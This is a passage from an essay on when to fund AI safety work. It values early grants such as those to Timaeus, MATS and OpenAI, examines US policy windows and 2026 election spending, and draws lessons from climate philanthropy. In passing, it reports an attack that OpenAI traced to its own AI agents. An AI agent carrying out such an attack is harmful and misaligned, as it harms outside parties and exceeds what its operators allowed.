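The calculation also leaves out dilution. Manifund treats each year's donations as if donors were buying shares in a start-up, and assumes the same fraction is for sale every year. In a real start-up, each new round of investment shrinks the stakes of earlier investors. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself every year, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the first donors' stake by about half, reducing their return from 53-fold to about 27-fold.

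A bigger problem with treating a grant like an investment is that the grant is a cost. A start-up's value rises when investors expect larger profits, but a $160 million grant is money that a donor will spend and could have spent on other safety work. The grant shows that Coefficient Giving thinks highly of Resolution, but not that Resolution has reduced any risk. Resolution says that all of its research bets could fail, and that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how the largest models work.

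A better measure would account for how much more good the money does at Resolution than it would have done elsewhere, and how likely it is that the Timaeus part would not exist without the 2023 donations. The table shows the value of each 2023 dollar in marginal 2026 dollars if Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. It leaves out the value of Timaeus's research before the merger.

| Extra good per dollar at Resolution | 10% chance that Timaeus needed the 2023 money | 50% chance |
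|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 13 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 27 |

The lower chance seems closer to the truth. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and that the regrants mainly let it start some months sooner and with more security. Chen remembers that everyone in the programme thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, and hesitated only over whose budget to use. A project with that reputation would probably have found another donor. Even so, a value of 2.7 after three years equals an annual return of 39%, which few investments match. The grant was probably very good, though much less extraordinary than 53-fold suggests. Manifund later described it as possibly the best of its year.

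A commenter on Manifund's post proposed that when a large funder backs a project, it should repay the small donors who gave earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar. Repayment would encourage small donors to give without waiting for larger ones. But it would also reward them for guessing what Coefficient Giving will fund, which is different from finding good projects that Coefficient Giving will miss.

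### Early support for MATS

MATS, the research training programme, has the strongest record of any early field-building project. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it trains more than 100 people a year and that one recent graduate won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference. MATS counts 80% of its alumni as working in AI safety and security, but some would have done so anyway. If 50 of every 100 alumni would have entered the field without the programme, it added 30 people per 100 alumni.

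The early cohorts probably gained more from MATS than later ones do. Berger now lists several similar programmes, including the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA-AI, so a strong applicant whom MATS rejects today can apply to other programmes. MATS also helped donors find Timaeus. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind Timaeus's first funding, had supervised its founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS, and so knew more about Hoogland than other donors did.

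Manifund's claim that the first gift to MATS was worth "orders of magnitude more" than a gift today is harder to defend. Suppose the first gift was 1% of all the money MATS has ever received, and that MATS does 50% more good per dollar than other uses of the money. If MATS would never have existed without that gift, the gift was worth 50 times its size. If there was only a 10% chance that MATS depended on it, it was worth five times its size. Either result would be excellent, but a hundredfold advantage would require a tiny first gift or a programme far better than the alternatives. When Hubinger later made a grant to MATS itself, Manifund (2025) found it less exciting than his grants to people he had mentored there, because those people had less money and attention.

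### What the largest funder thinks of its own record

Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal to other donors describes nine successes and no failures from ten years of AI safety grants. The successes include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which collects data on AI and chip supply chains for policymakers, and Theorem, a nonprofit turned start-up that builds tools for checking AI-written code.

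Berger, the foundation's chief executive, is more critical in his annual letter. He thinks its early view of AI and its investments in field-building "seem very prescient in hindsight." But disappointment with the results of its technical safety grants, along with trouble hiring senior staff, kept the foundation from expanding those grants sooner. It committed about $50 million to technical research in 2024, a pace Berger now considers too slow.

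This fits Ord's 2014 guess that early money would do far more for a field's growth than for specific research. It also shows how the results of old grants can mislead a donor about new ones. The foundation may have been right that its earlier technical grants had achieved little, but by 2024 more capable models had made the same kind of research more productive.

### The OpenAI grant

The most disputed early grant went to OpenAI in March 2017, when it was still a small nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other director for overseeing its safety and governance work. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI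 safety grants combined.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research it funded. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence over events than groups working only on safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

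The foundation planned to ask later whether OpenAI was still a leading AI company and whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI is clearly still a leading company, but the partnership's effect is much harder to judge. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had checked messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time thinking about safety and governance. The commenter added that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed.

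Critics worry most that the grant sped up the development of dangerous AI. The same commenter thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round of money before 2019 and created its for-profit company sooner, or that its first backers would have given more. Another participant replied that extra money buys extra attempts at a breakthrough. In their example, each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success, so $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance. For a lab that can already afford 300 attempts, the same $30 million adds only about one percentage point.

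OpenAI was somewhere between these cases. Its founders had pledged up to $1 billion, but it spent about $32 million in 2017, judging by a critic's figure for its cloud computing bill. The grant paid $10 million a year, nearly a third of that. It probably helped OpenAI, but not enough to decide whether it survived.

The foundation's approval may have mattered more than its money. Hoffman argued that OpenAI gained credibility as a safety project by accepting the grant. A supporter, who thought the grant was quite likely the foundation's best ever, agreed that its main risk was encouraging people worried about AI to work at OpenAI. The supporter guessed that all such staff together had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not the reason most of them worked there. If the grant caused 1% of that speed-up, the world would have lost two to eleven days of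 preparation. Safety donors pay for about $5 million of work a day at 2026 spending levels, so by this very crude measure the harm would be about $9–54 million, similar to the size of the grant.

Opinions of the grant have also shifted with the news. In 2023 one commenter thought the grant had proved worthwhile because OpenAI had promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but the team lasted only ten months. Karnofsky had already left OpenAI's board because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, which included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety soon left.

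Some critics blame the grant for what followed, while others think the mistake was failing to keep the seats. A defender pointed out that Altman might well have stayed out, and that the same critics would then probably be praising the grant. That is a good reason not to judge the 2017 decision by its outcome alone. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, recorded before the dismissal, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. He thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and said that the seat had let the foundation take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

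The $30 million grant to OpenAI is the clearest example of an opportunity that was only available early, since no donor could get a seat on OpenAI's board for that amount today. But the foundation later lost the influence it had bought, and nobody can say with confidence whether the grant's overall effect was good. One critic estimated that the money could instead have funded a group the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for four to ten years.

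### Why hindsight flatters early grants

Older grants have had more time to succeed. Suppose every project has a 2% chance each year of a breakthrough that its funders would want to publicise. A grant made eight years ago would have had a 15% chance of producing one by now, compared with 4% for a grant made two years ago. The older grants would look nearly four times as good even if donors were equally skilled in both years and the projects were equally good.

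Funders also name their successes publicly and keep their failures private. Sempere did not publish his grant-by-grant notes because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects in its review of the 2015 competition for similar reasons. These are decent reasons, but they mean donors hear about Timaeus and MATS far more often than about projects that failed.

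Credit for Timaeus is difficult to divide, since Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MATS's donors and Coefficient Giving can all claim part of it. Sempere mentions one solution, the Shapley value, which averages what each funder adds over every order in which the funders could have joined. If a project is worth 10 and either of two funders would have paid for it alone, each gets credit for 5. But neither has any counterfactual impact, because the other would have funded the project anyway. A donor choosing when to give needs to know their counterfactual impact, and early donors who add up their shares of credit will overestimate it.

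Harm rarely appears in these reviews. The lowest rating on Sempere's scale is "not successful," so a grant that made things worse would count the same as one that did nothing. Richardson, however, worried that the $200,000 for Epoch AI's benchmark might help companies train more capable models, because current training methods need good tests to reward correct answers. He couldn't check because the details were confidential. Early grants may be especially prone to this problem, since a donor who helps start something shares responsibility for what it becomes.

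### Early against late on equal terms

No published study seems to compare early AI safety grants with later ones using the same standard and allowing the same time for results. The existing reviews can't be combined to do this because they used different standards. The staff who reviewed the 2015 competition would have funded 13 of 37 projects themselves, while Sempere found that 11 of 23 had met expectations. These figures don't show that donors got better between 2015 and 2019.

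Most of the successes also came early in a project's life rather than early in the field's history. Open Philanthropy's large grants to Redwood Research began in 2021, Epoch AI dates from 2022, and Timaeus got its first money in 2023, eight years after the Future of Life Institute's competition. These cases support looking for new projects that other funders have not yet noticed. They are much weaker evidence that a dollar did more in 2015 than in 2023, or that it will do more in 2026 than in 2029.

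The amount of money available also matters. A critic of the Long-Term Future Fund listed grants to online creators who had produced very little and to independent researchers who had published no papers. A manager of the fund replied that speculative advocacy grants had rarely worked out, and that the fund had made the grant at the centre of the complaint when donors had much more money and its standard for funding was much lower. That grant may look bad because money was plentiful that year, which has little to do with how young the field was.

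A fair comparison would take a random sample of grants from several years and have each one rated two years after it was made by judges who had no part in choosing it. The judges would estimate what would have happened without the money and count any harm. The comparison would need about 170 grants from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 55%. Manifund made 185 grants before its 2025 round and 146 during it, which is nearly enough, though projects often received several of them. The Long-Term Future Fund has a longer history. Its manager said that the fund should publish more reviews of its past grants, but that it had been unhappy with the reviews it had already paid for.

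Even that study would give only a success rate, which counts Timaeus and a well-run workshop as equal successes. If one project in 200 does most of the good, comparing the average value of a dollar donated in two periods would probably require data on thousands of grants.

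## Do policy windows favour giving now or later?

Policy grants are even harder to compare across years than research grants, because lawmakers can ignore a proposal for a decade and then pass it within months, often with no change except in the politics. A donor who funds lobbying too early may get nothing for it, and a donor who waits for lawmakers to take an interest may find that they lose it before the money can have any effect.

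### How a window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of policy windows in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which describes three streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials and the public come to see a problem as needing attention. In the policy stream, experts draft solutions and argue over them. The politics stream covers the national mood, interest groups and changes of government. A policy window opens when the three meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity to join the streams.

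Solutions often have to be ready before a problem gets attention because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, policymakers' attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that many windows open but most close before anyone uses them. Advocates may write a proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to, as Evaluation Exchange's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* (2007) describes. Proposals tend to do better if they are workable, affordable and popular, and if they fit what decision-makers already believe. *Travelling Far and Wide?* adds that someone in an elected leadership position must be willing to build a majority.

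Elections, disasters and international agreements can open a policy window, according to *Assessing agricultural gene editing regulation in Latin America*, and advocates who miss one must wait for the next. Donors can predict when elections will happen, but not when accidents will. They can pay people to draft laws and get to know officials, but they can do much less to make the public worry about AI.

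### What ChatGPT opened, and what closed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year governments were holding summits on AI safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and their safety test results. Days later the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and both countries announced AI safety institutes.

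The federal part of this window closed quickly. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In February the US and UK refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Both governments took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names that year, but the institutes carried on.

State governments continued to legislate on AI safety. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar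 law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them at the federal level, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

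Legislatures can also weaken laws after passing them. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) thought the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. And most bills never become law. The technology industry's trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%.

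### The window of 2026

In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill on advanced AI that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack that OpenAI soon traced to its own AI agents. A week after the disclosure, Trahan and Obernolte introduced their bill as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk." This order of events matches Kingdon's account, because the draft was ready weeks before the attack gave lawmakers a vivid problem for it to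 solve.

By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, though a law might not come quickly (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. A weak measure like this can close a policy window early if it lets politicians claim they have dealt with the problem.

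The accord did not have that effect, at least before the November midterms. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

A strong federal law still faces two obstacles. First, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Second, the election may have made the FRONTIER Act stronger but lost it the support of its Republican co-author, Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the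 changes.

The second obstacle is that many voters are angry about data centres rather than catastrophic risk. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That bill is further along than any bill on catastrophic risk. Public anger about AI opens a policy window for whichever solution seems to address it, and safety advocates can't assume that theirs will.

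### What earlier money had made ready

The 2023 executive order on AI is the best-documented case of philanthropy preparing for a policy window. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the order's reporting rules. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, only months before the order, but officials had trusted RAND for decades. A new group could hardly have done the same with that sum. Trump later revoked the whole order, including the reporting rules, so even a grant that helps shape policy may have little lasting effect.

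The US safety institute also benefited from earlier grants. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. His nonprofit had earlier started the testing group that became METR. Donors had helped build a small group of people who knew how to test models for dangerous abilities before any government wanted to hire them.

Controls on AI chips took longer. In mid-2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI held a conference in Washington with RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Foundation for American Innovation, attended by more than 150 experts, researchers and policymakers (Gleave, 2025, *AI in 2025*). The proposals included a bill by Congressman Bill Foster to make chips report their location, which would make smuggling harder. In November 2026 an espionage scandal at Nvidia, involving a customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, made chip exports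 urgent in Congress. Lawmakers circulated revised versions of several existing bills, including the Chip Security Act, to attach to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions.

Coefficient Giving had paid for some of the think tanks' work on chips, but nobody has traced a particular clause to a particular grant. Donors probably made the proposals better and more detailed. Congress might well have acted on chips without that funding, because many members who have no interest in AI safety want to keep chips from China.

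State laws have prepared the way for federal ones. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January, as will Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has a bill with the same three main parts as SB 53. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back. He objects to the three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." So the money advocates spent on SB 1047 was not all wasted when Newsom vetoed it, although no one could have promised donors that in 2024.

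### What influence costs now

In 2025, advocates of early giving estimated that safety groups spent about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, up from almost nothing a couple of years before. People in the AI industry had just announced plans to spend more than $100 million opposing regulation.

Election spending has since caught up. Public First, a network that favours stricter rules and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its main opponent, Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million.

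The AI industry still spends far more on lobbying than AI safety groups do. According to a 2026 appeal to donors, the industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. Eight large technology companies spent about $320,000 on lobbying for each day Congress sat in the first half of 2025. Those companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, but the gap is still large.

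Economists often model contests like these by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If safety groups spend S and their opponents spend O, the safety side wins with probability S / (S + O), and its next dollar raises that chance by O / (S + O)². The table compares the value of that dollar at different levels of spending.

| Safety side spends | Opponents spend | Value of the safety side's next dollar |
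|---|---|---|
| $10M | $100M | 100% (starting point) |
| $30M | $100M | 72% |
| $30M | $300M | 33% |
| $63M | $54M | 48% |
| $63M | $140M | 41% |

If both sides triple their spending, the next dollar is worth a third as much, and a donor needs a 200% return to justify waiting. Advocates of early giving had this in mind when they warned that a boom in AI shares would enrich their opponents too. The last row shows the result if Leading the Future had spent all of the $140 million it said donors had committed. The first and fourth rows compare lobbying with election spending, so they give only a rough idea of how the value of the next dollar has changed.

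AI donors on both sides could spend far more in 2028, given that the cryptocurrency industry's main political committee spent $166 million in 2026 and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The model assumes that money decides the outcome, and the 2026 results give reasons to doubt it. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The model would have given him a 65% chance, but he lost. That is only one race, and the overall win rates are even weaker evidence. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Public First backed 17 and 10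 won.

Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

Bores's defeat also had an effect that no donor could have planned. It angered many OpenAI employees, who pressured the company's president into withdrawing a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, which had opposed Bores. The withdrawn donation was larger than the amount Public First had spent on the losing side of the race.

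### Does public attention make later money better or worse?

In 2025, almost no one chose a candidate because of AI policy. Advocates of early giving predicted that this would change after a serious accident or large job losses. Politicians would then follow public opinion, and money would matter less. Donors can now check this prediction.

The public has become much more concerned since then, and the industry's money seems to have lost some of its power. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's explanation is that primary money does more to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Both explanations could be true. The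 biggest exception was a South Carolina Senate race, where Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost in a heavily Republican state. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed lost. It was also a terrible year for Republicans, so AI money may have had little to do with their losses.

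The same reasoning applies to safety money. Suppose public concern helps the safety side as much as another $200 million of campaigning would. At 2026 spending levels, that side's chance of winning rises from 54% to 83%, but its next dollar raises that chance by only 14% as much as before. A donor who waited for public concern to grow would do more good by waiting only if winning had also become more than seven times as valuable.

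Influence over policy could become more valuable if attention to AI grows, because attention changes what lawmakers are willing to pass. Influence over a Congress that is considering audits and emergency shutdown powers is worth much more than influence over one that will only hold hearings.

Voting thresholds can also make later giving more valuable if support for a bill grows over time. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes, and ten senators each have a 30% chance of supporting it. If 50 others are certain to vote for it in an earlier Congress, all ten must join, and winning over one of them makes almost no difference. If 56 others are certain in a later Congress, only four of the ten must join, and turning one senator from a definite no into a definite yes raises the bill's chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

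Which effect is larger probably depends on what the money buys. Advertisements telling voters to worry about AI are worth less once voters are already worried. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. But voters don't have opinions about how to define a frontier developer or who should pay for an audit. Lawmakers settle those details with the people who are there to advise them, and these will include industry lobbyists. In the new Congress, a dollar spent on expert advice about bills is probably worth more than it was two years ago, and a dollar spent on raising public concern is probably worth less.

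Predictions about when windows will close have a poor record. Speakers at the 2025 Washington conference gave the government about 1,000 days, until February 2028, to set up effective rules. In 2026 some advocates urged donors to give before the midterms, saying windows were closing. The midterms then produced a Congress much more interested in regulating AI. Predictions of new windows have been wrong too. One participant in the 2025 discussion of AI company shares had expected the 2023 extinction statement to bring in far more donors, and it mostly didn't. Others said the collapse of FTX had hidden the growth.

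### Paying early for drafts and relationships

Advocates of early giving argue that politicians turn to people they already know when a crisis makes a subject urgent, and that small laws lead to larger ones. The US Civil Rights Act of 1957 was weak, but it set precedents for the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965.

Suppose that a useful policy window has a 30% chance of opening each year, that a new group needs 18 months before it can use one, and that the work stops mattering in five years. If a donor funds the group now, it has a 71% chance of being ready for at least one window. If the donor waits a year, the chance falls to 59%, so the donor would need to earn about 21% on the money during that year to make up for the delay. That is a substantial return, but many AI investors have earned more.

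Waiting to give until a policy window has opened is much worse than giving beforehand. A group that needs 18 months to prepare, and starts only when the window opens, will miss any window shorter than that, however much money it gets. Biden's executive order on AI was revoked less than 18 months after he signed it.

The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping a group funded between policy windows. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress on AI safety, ran out of money in 2025, about a year before Congress became much more receptive. A supporter blamed the centre's hiring mistakes and funders who set an unreasonably high standard for advocacy. A donor who gave to the centre in 2023 to prepare for such a window would have lost much of the benefit. Early gifts to policy groups are worth more when someone is likely to fund the groups until a window opens.

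Existing groups can use late money better than new ones can. RAND, for example, already had its staff and reputation when its 2023 grants arrived. So a donor could reasonably give a small sum every year to keep a capable group going and save a larger sum for when Congress is ready to act.

Donors can hold election money longer still. Public First launched some months after August 2025 and had spent $63 million by November 2026, so a new network can raise and spend a large sum in about a year. The main limit is the election calendar. Leading the Future put $27 million into the 2026 primaries, and the next congressional primaries are in 2028. A donor who wants to influence those races loses little by waiting until late 2027, provided the groups can still hire staff and choose candidates in time.

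Work on bills is more urgent, because the new Congress meets in January 2027 and already has many plans to choose from. Crowell & Moring describe seven for the safety of advanced models alone, ranging from a required shutdown switch to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lawmakers probably need help comparing these plans, finding errors and agreeing on one version more than they need an eighth. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to look into the causes of AI accidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community, so experts who want to be consulted after the next accident need to meet those members beforehand.

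### Are lobbying groups short of money while research groups are not?

Many advocates think the field has plenty of money for research and very little for politics. Their argument is mainly about 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby freely. Private foundations must follow extra rules when they fund such groups and can't pay for election campaigns. Some large funders also worry about their reputations. One advocate searched a list of 158 grants from Coefficient Giving's fund for advanced AI in 2025 and found only three that seemed to be for policy, none of them to a group that could lobby heavily. A reader pointed out several policy grants the search had missed, though the advocate thought these had also all gone to 501(c)(3)s. The one sizeable exception the advocate knew of was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

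In late 2025 the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US were all looking for money, according to *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors*. The job market is better evidence of a funding shortage than the groups' own statements. Research funders are short of people to lead projects, but a UK lobbyist with five or six years' experience who wanted to move into AI safety reported seeing only one or two suitable jobs in the previous six to twelve months. If that is typical, policy groups have candidates but lack the money to hire them.

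Critics of this argument think a group's legal form matters less than the type of work it does. *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, a donor's account of his choices, rates policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research. The 501(c)(3)s that campaign on AI risk also struggle to raise money, because few large funders like that kind of work. Lobbying is also hard to judge from outside. A donor can read a research group's papers but can't sit in on a lobbying group's meetings with senators, so some of the funding shortfall may reflect reasonable doubt about which groups are effective.

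The shortage is also less widespread than it was. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) linked to Public First, on condition that the group doesn't spend it on elections. That is twice the 2025 estimate of all safety advocates' annual spending on US policy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to committees that do spend on elections. Groups that an AI company is happy to support now have substantial funding, while those that want to halt AI development or want stricter rules than Anthropic does mostly don't.

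This gap will probably outlast the arrival of the Anthropic money, so crowding is a weak reason for donors to give to these groups soon. A better reason is that Congress could settle the main terms of a federal law in 2027. The groups will need money after that too. Colorado's law lasted two years before its opponents got it replaced with a weaker one, and Fiefia and others expect fights over state laws to continue whatever Congress decides.

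## What do climate and pandemic philanthropy show about timing?

Climate campaigners have experienced much of what AI policy donors may now be starting to face. They pushed for a sweeping federal law and lost, waited twelve years for another chance, won a different law, and then saw Congress repeal part of it. Donors who prepare for pandemics have watched governments spend trillions of dollars on an emergency and then lose interest in preventing the next one. Both fields are old enough for early grants to have succeeded or failed, but nobody can test what the same money would have achieved at a different time.

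### The 2007 climate plan

Six American foundations sponsored a joint strategy, California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). The consultants spoke to more than 150 experts and found that philanthropists were spending about $210 million a year on climate change. The strategy called for roughly $600 million a year more.

The consultants argued for acting quickly because new coal plants would lock in future emissions. China was building the equivalent of two 500-megawatt coal plants a week, and each would run for more than 50 years. Stopping a plant before construction prevents all of its emissions, while closing it after ten years prevents only about four fifths of them and requires persuading the owner to give up a working asset. The consultants warned that without bold action in the next decade, the world could lose the fight against global warming.

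The foundations moved quickly. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*, Hewlett committed $500 million in 2008, the largest grant in its history. Together with the Packard and McKnight foundations, it promised more than $1.1 billion to start ClimateWorks, which funds regional foundations and networks of experts. The political scientist Theda Skocpol reports in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the foundations committed this money over five years. That is about $220 million a year, enough to double the field's funding but well short of the amount recommended in the plan.

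Some of the plan's forecasts were wrong. California Environmental Associates thought the US would certainly adopt a carbon price and that only its date and design were undecided, but the country still has no national carbon price. The consultants also doubted that wind and solar power could replace coal fast enough, so they urged donors to push carbon capture, which traps a power plant's carbon dioxide and stores it underground. Nearly two decades later, only a handful of coal plants do this, while solar has become one of the cheapest sources of electricity. The plan also recommended backing wind and solar, and called its estimates for them conservative. Even so, donors with excellent advice misjudged which technology would take off, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness.

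The fight against coal plants is probably the best case for the early money, but the evidence is ambiguous. The plan estimated that spending $16 million to oppose new US coal plants would prevent 270 million tonnes of emissions, or about 17 tonnes per dollar. That estimate relied on information from the Energy Foundation, one of the plan's sponsors. Coal's share of US electricity has since fallen from about half to less than a fifth, but cheap natural gas was also replacing coal. Skocpol cites experts who gave gas most of the credit when US emissions reached a twenty-year low in early 2012. If the campaigners prevented only a tenth of the emissions the plan estimated, each tonne cost about 60 cents, which is still very cheap.

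Late donations did well here too. Michael Bloomberg gave $50 million to the Sierra Club's campaign against coal in 2011, when gas was already making old coal plants unprofitable. In China, meanwhile, utilities more than doubled their coal capacity after 2007, despite donors' spending there.

### Why the climate bill failed

In early 2009, a US limit on carbon emissions seemed within reach. Both presidential candidates in 2008 had supported cap and trade, in which the government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, had negotiated a detailed proposal. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill 219 to 212 in June 2009. Thirteen months later, Senate leaders gave up because they could not find 60 votes and no Republican would support any version.

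Skocpol blames a strategy built around private negotiations. She compares it with the campaign for health reform, which became law in March 2010. Starting in early 2008, the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies gave $27 million to Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and community groups that raised about $47 million in all. HCAN was organising in dozens of states before Barack Obama took office, and it kept pressing nervous Democrats when the health bill nearly collapsed.

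Climate donors spent far more, but mostly on experts, negotiations and advertising. One group, founded by the former vice-president Al Gore, spent $80–100 million a year. Clean Energy Works, the climate effort that most resembled HCAN, had about as much money as HCAN (about $50 million) and 200 organisers in 28 states, but it started only after the House vote, more than a year later than HCAN. This seems to be evidence for giving early, though what the early money paid for must also have mattered, because Gore's group had been active since 2006 and didn't save the bill either.

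Skocpol's critics think the comparison is unfair. The journalist David Roberts pointed out in Grist that health reform passed with Democratic votes alone, during a short period when Democrats had 60 senators. HCAN never won over a Republican. A climate bill needed Republican votes, because some Democrats from coal and oil states would never vote for it.

Eric Pooley worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the partnership, and defended its strategy in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that the opportunity arose with the 2008 election and that campaigners had no time to build a grassroots movement before the opportunity passed. This supports early giving as much as Skocpol's account does, since only a movement that already exists can use a sudden opportunity. But Pooley also thought conditions in the states weren't ripe for organising, and if he is right,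 money given in 2005 would have failed too.

Others put more of the blame on opponents. Joe Romm, also in Grist, gave them 60%. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) noted that most political analysts had also failed to foresee the Tea Party, the conservative movement that pushed Republican politicians to oppose the bill. Skocpol's explanation is plausible, but the two campaigns she compared differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much HCAN's early start helped.

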